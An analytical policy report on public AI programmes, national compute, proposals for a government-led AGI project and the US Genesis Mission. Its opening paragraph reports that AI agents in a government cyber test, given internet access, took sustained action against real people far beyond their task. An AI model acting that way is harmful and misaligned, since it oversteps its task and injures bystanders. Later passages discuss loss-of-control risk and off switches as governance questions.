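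Testing dangerous abilities also creates risks. In August 2026 the institute disclosed that AI agents in one of its cyber tests had taken sustained action against real people, well beyond their task. Staff had given the agents internet access so that they would have tools like a real attacker's. The institute paused its riskiest cyber tests, tightened internet controls, introduced live monitoring and reviewed how it designs tests. On 1 October it announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AI Security Institute, 2026) that most testing could resume. Officials who rely entirely on a company's test results avoid this danger but have no independent check on the company.

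The institute can now measure what models can do much better than anyone can make them reliably safe. In late November it warned that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work for more powerful systems. The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports this warning alongside Prime Minister Andy Burnham's call for an agreement among the G20 countries in 2027. The institute's directors also wrote the prime minister a public letter, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026). The taskforce's direct access to Downing Street has therefore continued through two changes of prime minister.

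### Four ways to provide public AI

Testing needs access to other people's models. Research and model building also need large computers, which governments have provided in several ways. *The Global Rise of Public AI* (Sitaraman and Parek, 2025) compares programmes in nine countries and regions and groups them into four approaches.

| Approach | How it works | Main attraction | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
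| Outsourced provision | Companies supply computing, models or tools to the public | Speed | Dependence on a few suppliers |
| Networked collaboration | The state funds universities, institutes and non-profits | Builds on existing research and trains people | Too small or scattered to rival companies |
| State-corporate fusion | The state acts through investment funds and companies it owns or influences | Direct influence over industry | Public and private interests become hard to separate |
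| Public options | The state creates and runs resources alongside private ones | Builds the state's own expertise | The state must recruit and keep the staff itself |

Most countries mix public and private provision. A government might fund a university computer that runs on a private company's chips and let start-ups use it. Sitaraman and Parek favour a larger public role, partly because they think the AI market is already too concentrated. They also argue, much as Bell does, that a government that outsources everything can lose the knowledge it needs to buy well.

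### America's donated research resource

The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) is meant to give American researchers computing, data and models that only large companies can normally afford. In January 2023, a federal task force proposed spending $2.6 billion on it over six years. President Biden ordered a pilot that October, and it opened in January 2024. The first 35 projects received computing time in May.

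The pilot combines government supercomputers with contributions from companies. Sitaraman and Parek treat it as a clear case of outsourced provision because the companies donated most of the resources. Amazon's cloud business supplied computing, while OpenAI and Anthropic gave access to their models. The donations let the pilot start within three months of Biden's order, but donors can choose what to give and when to stop.

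Taufer, Mihalcea and colleagues (2025), in *Now More Than Ever, Foundational AI Research and Infrastructure*, complained that Congress had still not fully authorised or funded the resource. They also warned that chips bought in a single round could end up "plentiful but obsolete". Their paper comes from an association of computing researchers, who would benefit from the money. Their concern about researchers moving to industry is well supported, though, since 71 per cent of new AI PhDs took jobs there in 2022, compared with 41 per cent in 2011. Even these advocates wanted the government not to compete with companies but to support work that companies neglect, such as basic research on why models succeed or fail.

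New York State went further with Empire AI. It provided much of the money and let scientists at partner universities guide the technical decisions. The computers are at the University at Buffalo, close to plentiful hydroelectric power. Federal officials later gave the Department of Energy's laboratories the central role in the Genesis Mission, a separate programme to use AI in science.

### Isambard-AI and the Edinburgh machine

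Britain built one large AI computer quickly but repeatedly changed its plans for another. In September 2023 the government chose Bristol as the site of Isambard-AI, and in November it announced a budget of £225 million. The machine has 5,448 Nvidia chips. A first section with 168 of them was running in 2024, and the whole system opened in July 2025, 22 months after the site was chosen. Isambard-AI is mainly a networked collaboration because the University of Bristol runs it, but it is also partly a public option because the government controls who gets time on it.

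In October 2023 the government also promised Edinburgh an "exascale" computer, able to perform at least 10¹⁸ precise calculations per second, at a cost of about £800 million. The Labour government elected in July 2024 shelved it within a month, along with £500 million for AI computing elsewhere, saying its predecessor had never set the money aside. The University of Edinburgh had already spent £31 million on a building for it. In June 2025 the same government revived the project with up to £750 million.

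The ten-month gap saved little and delayed a machine whose components improve every year. Even so, the original promise was a poor one if ministers had not budgeted for it. Isambard-AI avoided a similar gap partly because it cost less and its builders had already started work.

The AI Security Institute has priority access to these national systems, which it says are worth more than £1.5 billion in total. Researchers need computing power to modify models and study their internal workings, even if they never train a large model.

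### Europe's factories and gigafactories

In January 2024 the European Commission proposed "AI factories", which combine public supercomputers with data, training and technical help for researchers and small companies. The EU's joint supercomputing body chose the first seven sites that December and had chosen 19 by October 2025. The EU and its member states planned to spend about €10 billion on supercomputers and AI factories between 2021 and 2027.

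The most powerful machine attached to an AI factory is JUPITER, at Jülich in Germany. It opened in September 2025 with about 24,000 chips of the same type as Isambard-AI's, and cost about €500 million, including several years of operation. But Europe had planned it as a general scientific supercomputer before the AI factories programme existed, so it is weak evidence that the programme can build quickly.

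The Commission announced much larger "gigafactories" in February 2025. It proposed €20 billion for up to five sites, each with around 100,000 advanced chips, and expected private investors to share the cost. The sites would be large enough to train frontier models if someone in Europe had the skills and wanted to.

Many scientists need less computing power than the AI factories offer. Sipos, Andreozzi and colleagues (2026), in *AI in the EGI e-infrastructure*, argue that AI in science has shifted from training new models to adapting existing ones, and that a few chips can now do work that once required a cluster. They see the AI factories as best suited to large-scale training, and federations of research centres such as their own as best suited to adapting models and keeping them running. Their organisation, EGI, promotes itself as a provider of that service, so they have an interest in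 the argument. But EGI already gives researchers access to six models from Europe, the United States and China, including Kimi K3, none of which it trained.

### China's state funds and private companies

China's programme is harder to measure because the state, state-owned firms and private companies all contribute. In February 2022 the government launched "Eastern Data, Western Computing", a plan for eight regional hubs that would move data processing from the crowded east to western provinces with more land and energy. By mid-2024 officials put direct investment in the hubs at 43.5 billion yuan (about $6 billion) and reported that customers were using only about 63 per cent of the server space. Some spare capacity is normal in a growing network, but building data centres in a region does not guarantee demand for them there.

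In January 2025 China set up a national fund of 60 billion yuan (about $8 billion) to invest in AI companies. A month later Alibaba, a private company, said it would spend 380 billion yuan on cloud computing and AI over three years, more than six times the size of the national fund. Private firms also built the best-known Chinese models. DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund, and Moonshot, a start-up, developed Kimi K3.

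Sitaraman and Parek classify China as a case of state-corporate fusion because the government has so much influence over its leading technology firms. That influence lets officials steer private research in ways that most democracies cannot, but it does not show that the state itself could build a comparable model. Tran (2026), in *Who Can Change Course?*, also cautions that English-language evidence covers Chinese finance and the programmes' results unevenly.

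### Switzerland's public model

In September 2025 two Swiss public universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus, a language model anyone can use and adapt. They had started the wider research initiative behind it in December 2023. They trained the model on Alps, a public computer with more than 10,000 chips. Alps cost about 100 million Swiss francs and opened in September 2024.

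The larger version of Apertus has 70 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers a model learns in training. It was trained on 15 trillion tokens, or pieces of text, in more than 1,000 languages. Its developers published the training methods as well as the model, and honoured website owners' requests not to use their text for AI. Companies could do the same, but the leading ones usually keep their data and methods secret.

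Apertus is a working public option that came out of networked collaboration. It competed well with other fully open models but was far behind the best commercial ones when it appeared. Part of the reason is the scale of the training. A common rule of thumb is:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

For Apertus, this gives 6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.5 × 10¹³), or about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations. The US reporting rules that Trump revoked in 2025 had applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, about 16 times as many as Apertus used.

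### Could a public computer train a frontier model?

The time a computer needs to train a model depends on how many operations the training takes and how fast the chips can work together:

training time = total operations ÷ (chips × operations per second per chip × utilisation)

Utilisation is the share of the chips' theoretical speed that a training run actually achieves. It is always well below 100 per cent because chips spend time waiting for data and for each other. Each of Isambard-AI's chips can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second in the type of arithmetic often used for training. At 40 per cent utilisation, a run of 10²⁶ operations would take:

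10²⁶ ÷ (5,448 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4) ≈ 4.6 × 10⁷ seconds

That is about 531 days, or roughly a year and a half. The government advertised a speed for Isambard-AI about four times higher than this calculation uses, but that figure assumes less precise arithmetic and a shortcut for skipping zeros. The same formula gives these times for other public machines:

| Computer | Chips | Time for a model like Apertus | Time for 10²⁶ operations |
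|---|---|---|---|
| Isambard-AI | 5,448 | 33 days | 531 days |
| JUPITER | About 24,000 | 8 days | 121 days |
| Planned EU gigafactory | About 100,000 | 2 days | 29 days |

The gigafactory would probably have faster chips than the table assumes, but keeping 100,000 of them busy would also be harder. At 20 per cent utilisation, all the times in the table would double.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that most Claude models released that year used fewer than 10²⁶ training operations, including some that advanced the frontier. Until recently, most people would have considered that number the minimum for a frontier model. Outside estimates of Anthropic's training compute had usually been too high. If one of these Claude models took 3 × 10²⁵ operations, Isambard-AI could in principle do the same amount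 of training in a little over five months.

This calculation makes a publicly built frontier model look more feasible than companies' budgets suggest, and anyone proposing a single government-led project could fairly cite it. But it covers only one successful run using the whole machine. Developers also use a lot of computing for experiments, failed attempts and data preparation, and other British researchers would have to wait to use the machine. Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in capability to better algorithms, which the companies do not publish. A government with the same number of chips but older methods would get a worse model. Kaplan still describes compute as "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, since researchers need it to find better methods.

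Companies have far more computing power and money for such experiments. Egan and colleagues report that the United States has about three-quarters of the world's AI computing power and that private owners hold almost 94 per cent of the American share. They add that four American companies were expected to invest up to $320 billion in AI in 2025, roughly a thousand times what Isambard-AI cost.

Owning the computer also does not remove other kinds of dependence. Tran points out that a model running on a country's own soil may still rely on foreign chips, software and updates, and that leaving a supplier can be very expensive for a public service even when the law allows it. Isambard-AI, JUPITER and Alps all use Nvidia chips. Tran offers a more useful test, which is whether officials can judge a system without its supplier's help and have a workable alternative if the system proves unsatisfactory.

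By that test, Britain's newest public laboratory, the AI Biosecurity Lab, will start with a weakness. In October 2026 the government committed £100 million to the lab, which will use AI to detect biological threats, but OpenAI and Anthropic will supply up to £200 million in credits for their models.

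## 2024–2026: proposals for a single government-led AI project

Most public AI programmes since 2023 have tested companies' models or provided computers for researchers. From 2024, some people proposed a single government-led effort, much closer to the Manhattan Project, to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that at least matches people at every kind of intellectual work. They disagreed about who should take part and how much the companies should keep.

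### A forecast, a recommendation and an alliance

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, predicted in *IV. The Project*, part of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, that the US government would be running some kind of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He expected officials to ignore the danger and then act suddenly, as they had in early 2020, when the country shut down for Covid-19 and Congress approved trillions of dollars within weeks. He thought the trigger might be a frightening demonstration of AI's abilities or the discovery that Chinese spies had infiltrated American laboratories.

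Aschenbrenner thought that no private company could protect its models from a determined foreign state, and that no chief executive should command what might become the most powerful weapon in the world. He also thought that competing companies would find it hard to slow down for safety, while a project with a clear lead could give up some of that lead to do so.

Aschenbrenner did not think the government had to buy the AI companies. He thought they might merge more or less voluntarily into a joint venture with the state and work for the Defense Department much as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do. A few hundred researchers would move to a secure site, and private firms would develop civilian uses later. He was not confident that the government would manage this well, but he was confident that the alternative was worse. In December 2026 the companies were still competing, so his forecast has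 about two years left to come true.

The idea reached Congress in November 2024. The first recommendation in the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* was to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. The recommendation, reproduced in Hyperdimensional's *Questions Unasked and Unanswered*, included two contracting measures. First, Congress would let the executive branch sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies. Congress usually provides money a year at a time, so longer commitments would make it easier to finance buildings that take years to complete. Second, the Secretary of Defense would give AI-related goods a "DX" rating, the higher of two priority levels for defence orders. Suppliers must fill DX orders before lower-rated and private ones, so the project could get scarce chips ahead of commercial buyers.

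These measures would make the companies contractors rather than replace them. The commission's case for urgency was weaker, and the Obsolete Newsletter called its evidence "threadbare". The Decoder's *US Congress pushes for Manhattan Project-style AGI program to outpace China* quotes the commission's judgement that the US and China were "neck and neck", but the commission was describing emerging technologies in general. It also defined AGI as matching or beating people in all cognitive domains, which is much harder to verify than a Moon landing.

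Haydn Belfield proposed a partnership between the United States, its allies and AI companies. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, he compares it to the F-35 fighter programme, in which several governments share the cost of an American-led project. The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan have firms that are essential for making chips, Britain and Canada have researchers, and France and Scandinavia have plentiful electricity. Washington would probably make the final decisions, but allies could object or leave.

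The partnership would begin with a pilot, in which it would promise to buy the next generation of chips and train one frontier model on them. It would expand only if the pilot went well. Later, chip makers might sell their best chips first, or even exclusively, to the partnership. Companies outside the partnership could still build smaller models.

Belfield ranked this option against the alternatives on seven criteria, with 1 as the best:

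| | Private companies | One national project | US-led allied project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Secure against theft | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Safe | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Unlikely to fuel a race | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Peaceful | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Hard to misuse | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Feasible | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The rankings are one scholar's judgements, and the allied project ranks last on feasibility. Belfield admits that the F-35 programme is notorious for delays and overruns. He also assumes that frontier models will keep needing enormous computers, and says the proposal would be much less compelling if better algorithms changed that. Kaplan's account of 2026, in which algorithms contributed more than larger training runs, weakens this assumption but does not overturn it.

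### Has AI reached the runway?

A huge budget helps only when engineers know roughly what to build. *Roadmap to a Roadmap* (Levin and Maas, 2020) uses "runway" for the period when scientists have made the main theoretical breakthroughs and a project on the scale of the Manhattan Project could develop the technology within several years. In 1932 the United States could have spent 40 per cent of its GDP on nuclear physics and probably still not have had a bomb by 1935, because nobody could have divided the problem into tasks for engineers.

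Levin and Maas saw three possibilities for AGI. Researchers might still need more basic science, they might already be on the runway without realising it, or a single late discovery might make AGI possible so suddenly that there was never a runway at all. In 2020 they thought the first was most likely. They suggested six signs to watch:

- a clear list of the problems that remain
- a known relationship between resources and results
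- progress that depends more on equipment than on rare insights
- several possible ways around each obstacle
- quick feedback from experiments
- changes in how companies and governments behave.

Companies' behaviour has changed most. In 2020 Levin and Maas noted that no AI laboratory had secured even several billion dollars a year, although five technology companies had research budgets above $10 billion. They took this as evidence that nobody had a convincing plan for AGI. By 2025, forecasts of AI investment by four American companies alone had reached $320 billion. The field looks very different by this test, although investors can be wrong.

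Progress may also depend less on rare insights than it did. Levin and Maas thought that money could reliably buy chips but not discoveries, since doubling the number of scientists does not double the number of ideas. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) reports that engineers at some frontier laboratories say AI now writes most of the code for the next generation of models. If AI systems can take over more of the research, spending on chips will increasingly add research capacity as well as computing power.

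The first sign is the weakest, because there is no agreed list of the steps between today's models and AGI, and Britain's AI Security Institute has warned that nobody can yet prove that current safety methods will work on more powerful systems. AI development is probably on course to produce much more capable models, but not models that a government could be confident of controlling.

This is a problem for proponents of a government sprint, which Levin and Maas defined as a project 10 to 100 times larger than existing ones and effectively beyond private means. Ten times $320 billion would be roughly a tenth of American GDP. The companies have in effect started the sprint themselves, so a government would have to contribute something other than a budget the size of the Manhattan Project's.

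Levin and Maas also warn that governments could start too early. Each might reason that if it could reach AGI quickly, its rival could too, and so begin before it was sure that AGI was within reach. They cite the Strategic Computing Initiative as a case in which DARPA wrongly believed its goal was within reach.

### What a Manhattan-sized budget would buy

In *How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?*, written for the research group Epoch AI, Berg and Ho (2025) estimated how large a training run the United States could complete by the end of 2027. They assumed strong political support and a government that gathers most of the country's AI chips into one project, but they did not recommend such a project.

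They started with two historical shares of GDP, which was then about $30.5 trillion:

0.4% × $30.5 trillion = $122 billion a year

0.8% × $30.5 trillion = $244 billion a year

The first is the Manhattan Project's share in its peak year, and the second is their figure for all of NASA at Apollo's peak. The Congressional Research Service puts Apollo alone at only 0.4 per cent.

Berg and Ho used the larger budget for three years and assumed that 80 per cent would go on hardware. A dollar bought about 2.2 × 10¹⁰ operations per second, and they expected this to improve by 30 per cent a year. Three years of spending would therefore buy 1 + 1.3 + 1.3², or 3.99, times as much computing power as the first year alone:

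0.8 × 3.99 × $244 billion × 2.2 × 10¹⁰ ≈ 1.7 × 10²² operations per second

The H100, the Nvidia chip they used as a unit, performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second, so this equals about 17 million H100s. They assumed a run of 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, at 40 per cent utilisation. Less precise arithmetic would double the speed:

1.7 × 10²² × 8.64 × 10⁶ × 0.4 × 2 ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁹ operations

Berg and Ho calculated their figure of 27 million H100s separately, by extending the trend in Nvidia's revenue to estimate how many chips the United States would have. They say these chips could perform about 3 × 10²⁹ operations in 100 days, although the speed and utilisation used above would give only 1.9 × 10²⁹. Their headline estimate is 2 × 10²⁹, about 10,000 times the computing used to train GPT-4 and 500 times that used for Grok 3, the largest known training run at the time.

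In standard servers, 27 million H100s would draw about 38 gigawatts of electricity at full load, including cooling. Berg and Ho estimated 7.4 gigawatts, assuming that newer chips would do the same work with less energy and that utilisation would be 40 per cent. For comparison, New York City uses 5.7 gigawatts on average. Power companies planned to add 8.8 gigawatts of gas-fired capacity in 2027, and the government could use the Defense Production Act to give the project priority.

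That power estimate may be too low. A chip waiting for data still uses a lot of electricity, so 40 per cent utilisation does not mean 40 per cent of maximum power. If Berg and Ho reduced the power in proportion to utilisation, removing that step would raise the total to 18.5 gigawatts, more than twice the new gas capacity.

Updating the budget makes little difference. If GDP has grown by about 5 per cent a year before inflation since mid-2025, it is now roughly $32.5 trillion. At the chip prices Berg and Ho used, the results are:

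| Share of GDP | Annual budget in 2025 | Annual budget in late 2026 | Training run with the newer budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4% | $122 billion | $130 billion | 6.3 × 10²⁸ operations |
| 0.8% | $244 billion | $260 billion | 1.3 × 10²⁹ operations |

Other parts of the estimate are more out of date. The government did not start a project in 2025, so three years of spending from January 2027 would end in late 2029. Much of the new power due in 2027 was already meant for data centres, and a project starting then would have to take it from them. Both budgets are smaller than the $320 billion forecast for four companies in 2025. The government would contribute mainly by combining the companies' chips. Berg and Ho thought this alone would make the largest project four or five times bigger and bring progress in computing forward by about a year.

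The value of such a large run is also less clear than it was. Most Claude models released in 2026 used fewer than 10²⁶ operations, so a run of 2 × 10²⁹ would be at least 2,000 times larger than theirs. It would very likely produce a better model, but nobody knows how much better. Berg and Ho warned that developers need time for intermediate experiments before such a jump, and that a war over Taiwan could cut off the chip supply.

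### Rivals, power and safety

A government that announces a race to AGI gives its rivals a reason to join. Chessen and Martell (2025), in *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, think the United States might lose that race because China is so good at building power stations and other large infrastructure. Belfield worries that a country that expected to lose might turn to cyberattacks, blockades or threats of military strikes. He thinks an allied project would be less alarming because its members would struggle to agree secretly on a surprise attack.

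Aschenbrenner expects China to pursue AGI whatever the United States does. He thinks a large American lead would leave time for safety work and for a deal in which other countries gave up their own projects in exchange for the benefits of AI. But the deal would only work if both sides recognised who was ahead, and earlier American officials misjudged both Germany's bomb programme and Japan's computer project.

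One project would also concentrate power. Belfield accepts that his partnership could reduce perhaps four frontier developers to one. Aschenbrenner argues that elected governments, courts and armed forces have centuries of practice in restraining dangerous power, while AI companies' special governance arrangements failed their first test. He suggests that the Senate should confirm the project's leaders. His argument is a good one against letting one chief executive control AGI, but it is less convincing against several companies under a capable regulator, because a state that built the most powerful AI itself would have no equally skilled organisation to check it.

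Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that fears advanced AI could cause human extinction, think a national project would be too dangerous. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* they rate its risks of war, lasting authoritarian rule and loss of control over AI as high, but its risk of misuse by outsiders as low. They rate the risk of losing control as equally high if governments leave AI companies alone, so their case against a national project in particular rests more on the risks of war and authoritarian rule.

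*Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* recommends that the leaders of any such project keep assessing whether they can control systems more intelligent than people, and stay free to abandon rapid development if they cannot. Stopping one project should be technically easier than stopping several, but it might be politically harder, since officials would have spent enormous sums and told the public that a rival was close behind. The Manhattan Project continued after its leaders learned that Germany had no bomb.

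### Private technology and public uses

Governments already depend on technology that is vital to their militaries but that they do not own. Private firms supply much of the electricity, steel and computing behind modern weapons, and the state protects the few steps that make a weapon distinctive. The state could treat AI the same way by buying general-purpose models and adding its own secret data and tools.

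Whether this would be enough depends on how much work it takes to turn a stolen model into a weapon. Claude Mythos Preview suggests it may not take much. Anthropic says the model had found thousands of previously unknown software flaws, so a thief would not have needed secret military software to make it dangerous. This strengthens Aschenbrenner's case for much tighter security, but the government could set security standards and help companies meet them without taking over the training of models.

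Chessen and Martell object to the Manhattan comparison for a different reason. The bomb had one use, whereas AI could be valuable in medicine, education, public administration and defence. They think countries gain most from a general-purpose technology by spreading it through the economy, so they propose a public, civilian programme modelled on Apollo. It would pay for AI education, help small businesses adopt AI, expand energy production, and support technical approaches that companies neglect.

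Much of this is sensible, but a programme with a long list of aims and millions of private users resembles the energy programmes of the 1970s more than Apollo. Its managers would need separate targets for each part to tell whether it was succeeding. The programme also need not compete with an AGI project, since Aschenbrenner expects private companies to develop civilian applications.

### The argument over nationalisation

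By June 2026 the debate had moved from contracts to ownership. Senator Bernie Sanders wanted the public to own half of each large AI company, and senior Trump administration officials had held early talks about federal stakes. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, opposed both in *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence*. He called full ownership "hard" nationalisation and equity stakes or profit-sharing "soft" nationalisation. He argued that competition reveals which ideas work, whereas under government ownership officials would choose which firms and technical approaches to support. He preferred broad taxes and general regulation. In July, Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism Wants To Nationalize AI Companies* accused Republicans of hypocrisy for supporting government stakes.

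In October, the journalist Spencer Ackerman argued the opposite in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, describing AI as a weapon of mass destruction that oligarchs should not control. Some readers thought he wanted a bailout, so he explained in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* that he meant expropriation, joking that the owners could have "$20 and bus fare".

Ackerman and Aschenbrenner both compare AI to a weapon, but Aschenbrenner wants the state to win an AI race, while Ackerman wants to take AI from owners he considers dangerous. Ackerman is also alarmed that AI companies are becoming part of the security state. Public ownership alone would not solve that problem, because the government that would own the companies also runs the security agencies.

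Thierer's argument is strongest against full ownership. Officials' fixed choices did a lot of damage in Japan's Fifth Generation project, and a state monopoly on AI would have no competitor to expose its mistakes. The argument is weaker against a small stake without voting rights, which would give the public a share of the profits but little control over research.

Expropriation would also be very difficult. The US Constitution requires fair compensation for property that the government takes, and Belfield estimates that compensation at market price would cost trillions of dollars. The government would acquire the companies' computers and models, but it could not force the researchers to stay. Many receive much of their pay in shares, which would become worthless under Ackerman's proposal.

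### Oversight before construction

Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock, of the Institute for Law & AI, want governments to prepare before deciding whether to build or heavily regulate anything, an approach they call "radical optionality". Nobody knows when transformative AI will arrive or what risks it will bring, but recruiting experts and setting up secure ways to share information takes years. If governments wait until the danger is obvious, they may have only clumsy options left.

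Winter and Bullock recommend that companies report their safety tests and security measures to the government, that independent auditors check the reports, and that the law protect employees who reveal serious risks. They consider the reporting burden small. Under the rule the Biden administration proposed, about five companies would have had to send one email every few months. They also want more money for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and a reserve of private experts officials could call on in an emergency.

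The proposals would let regulators update technical definitions instead of fixing them in law, where they can quickly become outdated. A California bill vetoed in 2024 covered only models that cost over $100 million to train. A few months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model built on an earlier one, whose final training run had apparently cost less than $6 million.

Winter and Bullock's proposals would give officials new powers that they might use badly, and for this reason the proposals leave out broader emergency powers. The proposals would also be useful if Aschenbrenner is right, since a crash project would go better with informed and experienced officials. Winter and Bullock argue that governments should spend an "almost unlimited" amount on preparation, but money alone cannot quickly produce more skilled evaluators.

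In *Early US policy priorities for AGI*, AI Futures makes the related complaint that supporters of plans modelled on Manhattan, Apollo or CERN, the European physics laboratory, rarely explain how a country would set up such a project or how it would end. AI Futures would start with a congressional select committee on AGI and a register of advanced chips. It also wants a way to modify data centres so that their chips can run models but not train them. Barnett and Scher want governments to build a similar but international "off switch", and eventually to use it to halt frontier development until researchers can show that it is safe to continue.

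Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, opposes a general halt but wants the government to be able to slow AI companies down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he proposed mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the laboratories, and government power to block risky training. He also suggested that companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

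David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). The suspicion is reasonable, because a large company can afford assessments more easily than a new competitor can. But the plan would also delay Anthropic's own models, and a rule that applied only to the most capable systems would exempt most small firms.

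Staffing is the more practical difficulty. A 90-day wait is useful only if officials can examine the model in that time and understand what they find. Amodei's plan would also need evaluators in several laboratories at once, and it would be hard to hire enough of them on the American centre's present budget.

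## 2025–2026: the Genesis Mission and government deals with AI companies

On 24 November 2025 President Trump ordered the US Department of Energy to start the Genesis Mission, a national programme to speed up science with AI. The order, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (White House, 2025), compares the programme to the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition. The mission gives scientists AI tools, the most capable of which come from companies. It does not aim to build AGI, or even a general-purpose frontier model.

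### The platform and its deadlines

The Department of Energy has 17 national laboratories, some of which grew out of the Manhattan Project. Trump told the energy secretary to connect their supercomputers, data and equipment in one system, the American Science and Security Platform. It would also include robotic laboratories that AI can direct and AI models trained for particular sciences. An AI agent could propose a new material, simulate it on a supercomputer, have a robot make and test it, and use the result to choose what to try next.

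Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, provides general leadership. Darío Gil, the department's under secretary for science, runs the mission. The order set these deadlines:

| Deadline | Task | Public sign of progress |
|---|---|---|
| 23 January 2026 | Send the White House at least 20 scientific challenges | Department published 26 on 12 February |
| 22 February | Identify available computers | Internal inventory |
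| 24 March | Choose first data and models, and plan how to add more | Internal plan |
| 22 July | Review robotic laboratories | Internal review |
| 21 August | Seek to demonstrate the platform on at least one challenge | Department promised researchers access on 22 July |
| 24 November | Report to the president | Order does not require publication |

*DOE Prepares Scientific Challenges for Genesis Mission* (Zhang, 2026) reports on the list of challenges, which the department published on day 80. This was within the 90 days the order allowed, 60 for a draft and 30 for White House review.

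The August deadline mattered most, but it only required the secretary to "seek to demonstrate" a working platform. A month before the deadline, the Department of Energy promised research teams access to agent software, companies' AI models and the laboratories' computers in *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected* (2026). Part of the platform was evidently close to ready, though a promise of access is weaker evidence than a scientific result.

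### Doubling science in ten years

Gil wants to double the "productivity and impact" of American research and development, which costs about a trillion dollars a year, within a decade, according to Nextgov's *Energy expects Genesis Mission will double R&D productivity in coming decade* (2026). That requires annual growth of:

2^(1/10) − 1 ≈ 7.2%

This would have to come on top of any gains from higher spending. *The Genesis Mission*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the ambition is justified because China is keeping pace with the United States, and in some areas outpacing it, in scientific publications, research facilities and AI tools for discovery. China's progress is a good reason to try, but it doesn't make the target easier to reach or check.

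Scientists have no agreed measure of research productivity. Papers are easy to count, but AI can help people write more of them without discovering more. The Genesis Mission order sets no target for doubling productivity, and it lets officials decide which "measurable scientific advances" to report each year.

The mission is also very broad, like the energy programmes of the 1970s. Its challenges range from fusion power to chip design, and more than a dozen federal agencies have joined. Individual parts can still have clear goals. For example, the department wants a quantum computer that can correct its own errors and do useful scientific work by 2028.

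### Following the money

The order provided no money. In seven places it makes the work depend on funds from Congress. Officials and companies have since announced large sums:

| Date | Sum | What it consists of |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | $320 million | Federal awards, largely to national laboratories |
| First half of 2026 | $293 million | Federal call for research proposals |
| July 2026 | Over $5 billion | Federal "commitments" |
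| July 2026 | Over $800 million | Partners' commitments |
| October 2026 | $159 million | 12 second-phase federal research awards |
| October 2026 | $2.4 billion | AI tools and computing credits from 11 companies |

These figures can't be reliably added together, because the $5 billion may include some of the smaller federal sums and the companies' October total may include what they pledged in July.

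The $320 million reported in *Genesis Mission Starting to Take Shape* (Zhang, 2025) came less than three weeks after the order, so the Department of Energy must have taken it from an existing budget. Kratsios announced the $5 billion commitment at a summit in July (Burt, 2026, *DoE Fires The $5 Billion Starter Gun For Its AI-Targeted Genesis Mission*). That figure may include money Congress had already given agencies for research, and it does not separate this from new appropriations or specify a number of years.

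Gil's comments suggest that there was little new money. In Axios's *Meet the official quietly leading Trump's science and tech push* (June 2026), he said that for the mission to last, Congress would have to appropriate more for science and write the mission into law. Much of the first year's federal funding was therefore probably existing research money, relabelled. Even if agencies spent the whole $5 billion in one year, that would be about 0.015 per cent of GDP, compared with 0.4 per cent at the peak of the Manhattan Project.

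The Department of Energy spread its research money widely. In July it selected 278 projects, with 168 led by universities, 87 by national laboratories, 19 by companies and four by non-profit organisations. The $293 million call would give each project about $1.1 million on average, but the largest, on nuclear energy, is due to receive $60 million over three years. Selection did not guarantee funding, because the department could still cancel during negotiations. After the October awards, the department's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) put the first-year total at 297 projects.

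Company contributions grew faster. The Department of Energy's *The Genesis Mission* (2025), an overview that officials keep updating, lists more than $800 million in partner commitments in July. Wilkinson (2026), in *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission Consortium*, reports that companies had promised $2.4 billion by October 11, including $1 billion from Nvidia, $500 million from AMD and $200 million from OpenAI.

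These gifts are mostly in kind rather than in cash. Microsoft's earlier pledge of $60 million, for instance, consists of $40 million in cloud and AI credits over three years and $20 million of engineering and other support. A credit is normally worth its face value to a researcher who would otherwise have paid that price, but it costs the company less to provide, especially if the company has spare capacity. Scientists who use the gifts also learn to use the donors' products. The donors decide what to offer and whether to renew it, as did the companies that donated to the American research resource in 2024.

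### Did Genesis take money from other research?

Reports in 2026 said Gil's office was diverting research funds to Genesis. Gil rejected the reports in a November interview with Zhang (2026), published as *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*. Critics told Axios that the administration's scientific goals were hard to reconcile with its cuts to federal science agencies.

The disagreement may depend partly on what counts as diversion. If officials moved $10 million from ordinary chemistry experiments to AI for chemistry, they could fairly say that chemistry had lost nothing, but a chemist whose experiment lost its grant would see a cut. The best test would be to compare several years of awards in each field, with AI projects listed separately. If Genesis grew while the other awards shrank, the critics would have a strong case.

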